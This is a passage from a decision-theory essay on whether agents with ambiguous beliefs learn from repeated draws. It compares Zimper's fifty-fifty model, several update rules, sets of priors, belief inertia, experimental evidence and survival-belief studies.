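The formula also ranks surprises oddly. δ′ is only 0.10 after ten blue balls in a row, which most people would find more surprising than five blues and five others in a jumbled order. After the jumbled sequence, δ′ is 0.97, because that sequence is 252 times less probable under the uniform prior.

A defender could reply that the agent does not need a large sample if it starts with more ambiguity. With λ = 0.5 and a uniform prior, an agent whose δ is at least 0.25 always reports one half, whatever it sees. This agent is ignorant in Zimper's strict sense from the beginning, and it resembles a survey respondent with little information much more than the agent with δ = 0.01 does. The result still depends on ambiguity rising with the data, because constant ambiguity would bias the reports without holding them at one half for every urn. If δ stayed at 0.25, the agent would report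 one half only while its ordinary estimate lay between 0.417 and 0.583. After many draws, it would report 0.514 for an urn that is 60 percent blue and 0.771 for one that is 90 percent blue.

Zimper calls the case δ = 0 "non-generic", meaning that it is a single point in the range of possible values, and describes fifty-fifty judgments as the generic outcome. The long-run result is therefore sensitive to exact additivity, but this does not establish how many people have a positive δ or whether they update it by this rule. For a fixed amount of data, the agent's report approaches the Bayesian estimate as δ approaches zero. So an agent who has a very small δ, and as few relevant observations as most survey respondents, behaves almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser.

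Ellsberg suggested the opposite, that when information consists of samples, ambiguity should fall as the sample grows. In the three-coloured urn example, a sample that raises ρ from 1/4 to 3/4 lifts the score for black from 0.5 to 1.5, much closer to red's score of 2. Ellsberg allowed that ambiguity may remain high when information is plentiful but unreliable or contradictory. That could explain why a well-informed person says fifty-fifty about a question on which experts disagree. Zimper's δ′ does not capture this, because it depends only on how improbable the data were under μ, so a thousand reliable draws from one urn raise it just as a thousand conflicting rumours do.

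## Other models of ambiguity, and what people do after seeing data

Whether an agent with non-additive beliefs can learn the share of blue balls depends on how it updates. In 2011 Zimper applied four update rules to the same neo-additive belief, in which an ordinary probability has weight 1 − δ and the best and worst cases share the weight δ. Only the full Bayesian rule can keep the agent's estimate near one half for every urn, and only if the agent is equally optimistic and pessimistic.

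### Four rules for one belief

The rules differ in how they treat the states that the data exclude. The full Bayesian rule is the Generalised Bayesian rule of the fifty-fifty model, under which those states yield what the act is now worth. Under the optimistic rule, the agent acts as if they would have brought the worst possible outcome, so any data are good news. Under the pessimistic rule, it acts as if they would have brought the best outcome, so any data are bad news. For an event A and data I, the optimistic rule is

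ν(A | I) = ν(A and I) / ν(I),

and the pessimistic rule is

ν(A | I) = [ν(A or not I) − ν(not I)] / [1 − ν(not I)].

Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker proposed a fourth rule in 1998, which revises the weights on an act's outcomes but keeps the ranks those outcomes had before the data arrived. Zimper calculates that under this rule the ambiguous part of a neo-additive belief cancels at the first observation, and the agent continues as an ordinary Bayesian.

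The table is for an agent with a uniform prior, δ = 0.01 and optimism λ = 0.3, that learns the total number of blue balls. Its estimate is the Choquet expectation of θ, which is 0.498 before any draws. The last column gives the limit of the number the agent would report to minimise squared loss, as in Zimper's fifty-fifty model.

| Update rule | Estimate, 7 blue in 10 | Estimate, 600 blue in 1,000 | Limit of the estimate | Limit of the best report |
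|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 0.63 | 0.33 | λ | one half |
| Optimistic | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1 | θ |
| Pessimistic | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0 | one half |
| Sarin–Wakker | 0.67 | 0.60 | θ | θ |

The optimistic estimate of an event A is the ratio of ν(A and I) to ν(I). Both terms approach δλ as the data become improbable, so the estimate tends to 1 for every event that the data leave possible. The agent ends up fully believing both that more than 90 percent of the balls are blue and that fewer than 10 percent are. Under the pessimistic rule, it ends up with zero belief in either.

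The best report, by contrast, depends on the update rule. After an optimistic update, the worst case has no weight, so the agent reports the posterior mean and learns θ. After a pessimistic update, all the weight on extreme cases goes to the worst one, and the agent settles on one half. Zimper's fifty-fifty result therefore requires both ambiguity and an update rule that leaves some weight on the worst case.

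Zimper rejects the Sarin–Wakker rule as a description of how people behave, because anyone who still shows an attitude to ambiguity after one observation cannot be following it. But the rule has an advantage that the other three lack.

### Keeping to a plan

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, and announces that it is not yellow. Before the announcement, people typically prefer to bet on red if yellow pays nothing, and on black if yellow also pays. After it, both choices are simply between red and black.

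An agent prefers to bet on red if yellow pays nothing and on black if yellow pays, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. If the agent satisfies consequentialism, it ignores what its acts would have yielded in the excluded states. It must then make the same choice in both cases, so in one of them it abandons the bet it preferred before. If the agent instead satisfies dynamic consistency, it keeps its earlier preference between acts that differ only in the states that remain possible, so it still bets on red if yellow would have paid nothing and on black if yellow would have paid.

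An agent that satisfies both conditions must obey the sure-thing principle. Suppose it prefers act f to act g when both yield h outside I. By dynamic consistency, it still prefers f after learning I. By consequentialism, it would still prefer f after learning I if both acts yielded h′ instead of h outside I. By dynamic consistency again, it must also have preferred f to g before learning anything when both yield h′ outside I. So any agent that violates the sure-thing principle must give up one of the conditions. Zimper's full Bayesian, optimistic and pessimistic agents give up dynamic consistency, while the Sarin–Wakker agent gives up consequentialism.

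The agent that settles on one half gives up dynamic consistency, and does much worse by its own initial standards as a result. Take δ = 0.01, λ = 0.5 and a uniform prior. After 200 draws in a known order, this agent announces one half whatever their colours. Before the first draw, it would assign a loss of about 0.084 to a plan of always announcing one half, and 0.006 to a plan of announcing the posterior mean after 200 draws. At that point, it would willingly sign a contract that forced it to announce the posterior mean.

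Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, gives another example of harmful information. An agent prefers a bet on an event with probability 3/5 to a lottery that wins a slightly smaller prize with probability 1/2. A ball is then drawn from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and yellow balls. The agent receives signal L if the event occurs and the ball is yellow, or if the event does not occur and the ball is black, and signal R otherwise. Because the mixture is unknown, the agent no longer knows how probable the event is after either signal. If it dislikes ambiguity enough, it takes the lottery whichever signal it receives, and would have done better to ignore it.

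### When ambiguity aversion leaves no trace

Dynamic consistency prevents this harm, but it can also hide an agent's attitude to ambiguity. Bade starts from an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Suppose an agent prefers the same lottery to betting on either black or yellow. It could toss a fair coin, bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails, and win the full prize with probability one half whatever the urn contains. This plan is better than the lottery, so an agent who can toss a coin and will carry out the plan never takes the lottery.

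Bade extends the argument to a large set of decision problems and a broad class of ambiguity-averse preferences. If a dynamically consistent agent has access to a randomising device, any choice it makes could also be the choice of some expected-utility maximiser.

A classical result in statistics illustrates this for the estimation of θ. Suppose an agent has no prior over θ and will see n draws. Before they begin, it chooses the plan whose expected squared error is smallest in the worst case over all values of θ. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann worked out this plan in 1950. After k blue balls the agent reports

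(k + √n/2) / (n + √n),

which is the posterior mean under the prior Beta(√n/2, √n/2). After 600 blues in 1,000 draws it reports 0.597. Though this agent prepares for the worst, its reports are the Bayesian estimates of an expected-utility maximiser, and they converge to the truth as planned samples get longer. It does behave like a different expected-utility maximiser for each sample size, because the matching prior depends on n.

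Bade's result weakens the link between ambiguity and ignorance. An agent that dislikes ambiguity and keeps to its plans makes choices that expected utility could also explain, so no one could tell from a record of its reports that it had given up expected utility. The result does not guarantee learning, however, because the matching expected-utility maximiser might have a dogmatic prior.

Bade proposes semi-consistency as a compromise. A semi-consistent agent sticks to plans that depend on signals about the world, but a coin toss unrelated to the urn does not change its ranking of the bets. It will therefore choose the lottery in Raiffa's example, and ambiguous signals will not harm it. The balls drawn from Zimper's urn are signals about the world, so a semi-consistent agent with δ = 0.01 would not plan to observe 200 of them and then announce one half.

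### Sets of priors

A set of ordinary priors can also represent ambiguity. In the maxmin model that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, the agent calculates an act's expected utility under every prior in the set and judges the act by the lowest value. The usual way to handle new data is to update each prior separately by Bayes' rule.

With one fixed urn, this agent can learn its way out of ambiguity. Massimo Marinacci proved in 2002 that if every prior gives positive probability to the true composition, all the posteriors concentrate on it. In a draft of their 2007 paper on learning under ambiguity, Epstein and Schneider work through an urn with four balls, of which either two or three are black. Write p for the prior probability of three. After n black balls in t draws, the posterior probability is

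p / [p + (1 − p) × 2ᵗ/3ⁿ].

If the priors in the set range from 0.1 to 0.9, then after 7 black balls in 10 draws the posteriors range from 0.19 to 0.95. After 75 in 100, they all exceed 0.9999, so it hardly matters which prior the agent uses.

*Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) extends Berk's result from a single prior that excludes the truth to a set of such priors. If the agent thinks the share of white balls must be either 1/3 or 2/3, but the true share is 3/5, every posterior concentrates on 2/3, so the ambiguity disappears even though the agent is wrong.

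As with a single prior, the exception is a tie, such as a true share of exactly one half. Marinacci and Massari consider an agent with two priors, one that gives the shares 1/3 and 2/3 equal probability and one that favours 2/3 by three to one. Whenever the two colours have come up equally often, both posteriors equal their priors again, and the forecasts for white are again 1/2 and 7/12. Ambiguity lasts forever in this case, but only because the true share lies exactly halfway between the two that the agent allows. They regard such ties as exceptional for independent draws, but are more cautious about real forecasting problems such as stock returns, where several models have long fitted the data about equally well.

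Ambiguity can persist if the agent does not know how the data arise. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, describe a series of urns with five balls each, all black or white. One ball has the same colour in every urn, decided by a single coin toss. A different administrator for each urn picks the other four, including at least one of each colour. The agent knows nothing else about how administrators choose. It can learn the colour of the shared ball, but past draws give it no reliable information about the next administrator's choices.

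The agent has a set of likelihoods as well as a set of priors. It can explain past draws by any combination of a prior and a series of likelihoods, but it discards combinations that make the data less than α times as probable as the best combination does. Ambiguity about the permanent ball may grow at first. For example, with α = 0.001, the range of posterior probabilities is wider after 10 or 20 draws than after 5 when 60 percent of the balls are black. The range eventually shrinks, unlike the ambiguity in Zimper's model.

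If more than half of the draws are black in the long run, the agent becomes sure that the permanent ball is black. However many more draws it sees, the chance of black in the next urn can still be anything from 2/5 to 4/5. An agent who wanted to minimise the largest possible error would then announce 0.6 rather than 0.5. If most of the draws were white, it would announce 0.4.

The conclusion depends on which features the agent thinks it can learn. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their model, like the ordinary Bayesian model, takes the division between learnable and unlearnable features as given. If an agent thought that none of the five balls was permanent and that any mixture was possible, it would have nothing to learn and could keep its probability judgment at one half forever.

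### Beliefs too open to learn

An agent with no information might want its set to include every prior over θ. But if it updates the priors one by one, it never learns, because the set contains a dogmatic prior for each value of θ that no data can change. After 600 blues in 1,000 draws, the agent's estimates still range from 0 to 1. Removing the dogmatic priors does not help. Even if the set consists of all Beta priors and no others, for any sample there is one concentrated enough to keep the estimate near 0.1 and another that keeps it near 0.9.

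Philosophers call this belief inertia. Peter Walley discussed how completely vacuous beliefs fail to respond to data in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, and James Joyce took up the problem in 2010. Aron Vallinder argued in 2018 that inertia is much more widespread than philosophers had thought. People who represent beliefs by sets of priors often do so because they think an agent should rule out only what its evidence rules out. Vallinder argues that inertia is hard to avoid without compromising that principle.

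This agent has a range of probabilities from 0 to 1, not a single probability of one half. But if it must announce a number and judges each number by its worst expected squared error, it chooses one half before the first draw and after every later one. It is therefore ignorant in the strict sense. This account is simpler than the neo-additive model and avoids two of its oddities, since neither the order of the draws nor the result of an irrelevant coin toss affects the report.

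The agent that Hodges and Lehmann studied is as open-minded about θ as the agent with belief inertia, but it reports 0.597 after 600 blues in 1,000 draws. It chooses a plan before seeing the data, whereas the agent with belief inertia reconsiders the worst case afterwards. So permanent ignorance depends on the agent abandoning a plan it would have preferred at the start, as it does in Zimper's model.

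Joyce accepted that someone this ignorant cannot learn, because learning from data requires some prior view of how the data bear on the question. This is a coherent position, but few people would accept that a thousand draws tell them nothing about an urn. Walley preferred to shrink the set. If it contains only the Beta priors with a + b = 2, the initial estimates still cover everything between 0 and 1, but after k blues in n draws they run from

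k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2).

After 7 blues in 10 draws, the agent's probability of blue ranges from 0.58 to 0.75, and after 600 in 1,000 it ranges from 0.599 to 0.601. The agent begins with no opinion about the chance of blue, but its priors cannot have arbitrarily large weight relative to the data.

Alberto Piatti and colleagues showed in 2009 that even small errors in observing the outcomes can undo this solution and bring inertia back. Suppose a clerk misreports each ball with a known probability of 1 percent. Walley's set contains priors under which it is nearly certain that every ball is blue. If reports were always right, a single report of "not blue" would rule this out, but now all 400 such reports could be errors. However improbable 400 errors are, the set contains a prior under which a ball that isn't blue is even more improbable, so the estimates again run from 0 to 1.

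A more robust reply is to discard possibilities that fit the data badly, as Epstein and Schneider do. Suppose the agent starts with all the dogmatic priors and keeps only those that make the data at least a tenth as probable as the best one does. After 600 blues in 1,000 draws, it keeps the shares from about 0.57 to 0.63. Vallinder's challenge still applies, because the cut-off of one tenth does not come from the evidence. But accepting some cut-off seems reasonable, since it lets the agent learn.

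### What thirty draws did

In 2011 Zimper knew of only one experiment that directly tested which update rule people follow. Michèle Cohen, Itzhak Gilboa, Jean-Yves Jaffray and David Schmeidler published it in 2000. It compared the full Bayesian rule with the pessimistic rule, which for a set of priors means keeping only those under which the news was most probable. Ellsberg's urn shows how the rules differ. A cautious full Bayesian agent who learns that the ball is not yellow still considers every mixture and prefers to bet on red, whose chance is at least one third. A pessimistic agent keeps only the mixture with 60 black balls and no yellow ones, and bets on black.

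Across the two samples, Cohen and colleagues could apply this test to 76 people whose earlier choices had shown ambiguity aversion. The choices of 42 people fitted the full Bayesian rule, those of 22 fitted the pessimistic rule, and those of 12 fitted neither. This supports Zimper's use of the full Bayesian rule over the pessimistic one. But both rules satisfy consequentialism, and an agent with neo-additive beliefs ends up announcing a probability of one half under either. A comparison with people who keep to their plans would tell us more about permanent ignorance.

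A later experiment gave people a series of draws and also asked what they had learned. For *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015) recruited 63 students at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. They used an urn with 20 red, 20 yellow and 60 blue balls, but told the students only that it held 100 balls. Each student answered 30 questions, which formed 15 pairs with the following bets.

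| Bet | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | middle prize | nothing | large prize |
| B | middle prize | middle prize | middle prize |
| A′ | nothing | nothing | large prize |
| B′ | nothing | middle prize | middle prize |

Students chose first between A and B and then between A′ and B′, or the other way round. The two bets in each choice pay the same amount on red, so by the sure-thing principle someone who chooses A should also choose A′. The middle prize was 40 to 80 rand and the large prize 75 to 150 rand, at about 10 rand to the dollar. Each student received the payout from one randomly selected choice.

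The 31 students in the test group drew a ball after every question, put it back, and saw what their chosen bet would have paid. The 32 in the control group saw no draws. At the end, everyone estimated the contents of the urn.

| Average estimate | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 30 draws | 25% | 21% | 54% |
| Without draws | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| True share | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The test group clearly learned, since its average estimates were close to those of a Bayesian who began with a uniform prior over all mixtures. After seeing 6 red, 6 yellow and 18 blue balls, that Bayesian would estimate 21, 21 and 58 percent. A few students could still have learned nothing. If one in seven had answered one third for each colour and the others had given the Bayesian estimates, the group would also have averaged about 54 percent for blue.

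Zimper's neo-additive model does not fit these answers well. Suppose an agent has δ = 0.01, λ = 0.5 and the same uniform prior, and announces all three shares together to minimise the sum of squared errors. After those 30 draws it would say one third for each, even if it updated only on the totals. Most of the students cannot have been agents of this kind, although the model could fit their answers if δ were much smaller and the agent updated on the totals.

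People in the control group, who knew nothing about the urn, gave each colour a probability of roughly one third, not one half. We would expect this if they divided probability equally among the listed options. We cannot tell from these answers what they would have said if the experimenters had asked only whether the next ball would be blue.

Nicholls and colleagues expected violations of the sure-thing principle in students' bets to fall faster in the test group than in the control group. Instead, they fell only in the control group, by about one percentage point per pair of questions. Over the 15 pairs, the test group violated the principle about 41 percent of the time and the control group about 20 percent.

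This evidence that data preserve ambiguity is weaker than it may seem. The test group already had more violations in the first pair, 32 percent against 22 percent, when its members had seen at most one ball between the two choices. The gap then widened by slightly less than one percentage point per pair, but the increase was not statistically significant. The test group also saw what each bet would have paid, so some members may have changed their choices in response to a win or a loss.

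Violations of this kind also need not come from ambiguity. Choosing A and B′, or B and A′, would have violated expected utility even if the students had known the exact contents of the urn. Nicholls and colleagues recognise this, and cite an experiment in which such violations declined when people with known probabilities saw the results of their choices. They could not explain why violations did not also decline among these students.

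Many of these students gave accurate estimates while their bets still violated expected utility. Zimper and Ma (2017), in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, built a model that allows for this kind of lasting violation. The agent forms posteriors only from priors that fit the data almost as well as the best one. A "stubbornness" parameter γ of at least 1 determines how much worse the fit may be, and more ambiguity survives when γ is larger (Zimper and Ma, 2015 version).

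In the simplest case, each prior is certain of one share t. If the true share of blue is θ, then in the long run the agent keeps the values of t for which

−θ log t − (1 − θ) log(1 − t) ≤ γ × [−θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)].

With θ = 0.6 and γ = 1, the agent keeps only the true share. With γ = 1.1, it keeps every share from about 0.42 to 0.77. If it chose the report that minimised its worst-case error, it would say 0.59. This model no longer describes someone who says one half, but it fits the students better than the fifty-fifty model does, because the agent's estimate stays close to the truth while its bets can still reflect ambiguity.

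### Chances of survival

Beliefs about survival should be a good place to look for failures of learning, because people have a lifetime to gather evidence. In Ludwig and Zimper's survey data, 50-year-olds were too pessimistic about survival and 80-year-olds too optimistic.

The 2013 published version of their model explains this by full Bayesian updating of a neo-additive belief. The stated chance of survival is then a mixture of λ, with weight δ, and the ordinary estimate p. The weight on λ lowers the answers of the young, for whom p is usually above λ, and raises those of the old, for whom p is below λ. As people get older they take in more data, δ rises, and their answers move closer to λ. Ludwig and Zimper estimated the few parameters from the survey and reported a remarkably good fit to average beliefs at different ages.

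The fit does not show that ambiguity grows with experience. Suppose that a 50-year-old man's true chance of reaching 80 is about 55 percent and an 80-year-old man's true chance of reaching 95 is about 10 percent. A constant δ of 0.69 and a λ of 0.35 then reproduce the men's average errors, about 14 points too low and 17 too high. This does not prove that δ is constant, since two parameters can always fit two numbers if values this large are allowed. But the change from pessimism to optimism can arise simply because surveys ask older people about less probable events. With or without learning, anyone who pulls all chances towards the middle will underestimate the high ones and overestimate the low ones.

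Max Groneck, Alexander Ludwig and Alexander Zimper put similar beliefs into a model of lifetime saving in 2016. The simulated people save less when young than they had planned, and keep more of their wealth in old age than people with accurate beliefs would. Both patterns resemble what economists observe in household data. But Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle obtained similar effects in 2019 by putting survival beliefs from a survey into a standard model. The success of such models is therefore evidence that mistaken survival beliefs affect saving, but it doesn't show what causes the mistakes.

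Heimer and colleagues suggest that people give too much weight to rare events, so a young person who thinks about accidents and violence will underestimate the chance of survival. Todd Elder argued in 2013 that survey answers about survival contain large measurement errors and do not reflect how steeply death rates rise with age. Some of the apparent optimism may be justified, since a survey is more likely to reach 80-year-olds who are healthier than the average person in a life table.

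The most direct challenge to the learning model comes from a 2021 paper by Nils Grevenbrock and the model's developers, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper. They let the distortion of survival chances vary freely with age and found that insensitivity to the true chances increased with age while relative optimism declined. Direct measures of cognitive weakness and optimism followed the same trends. They concluded that cognitive weakness becomes an increasingly important reason why old people overestimate their chances. An increase in δ with age could then reflect greater difficulty in judging probabilities, whereas the learning model attributes it to the accumulation of data.

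Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people of different ages about events with the same true probability. If answers were equally distorted at every age, the apparent change with age would come from the questions. If the distortion grew with age, they could then compare people of the same age and cognitive ability who had seen different amounts of relevant evidence. Under Zimper's mechanism, those with more evidence would give answers further from the truth.
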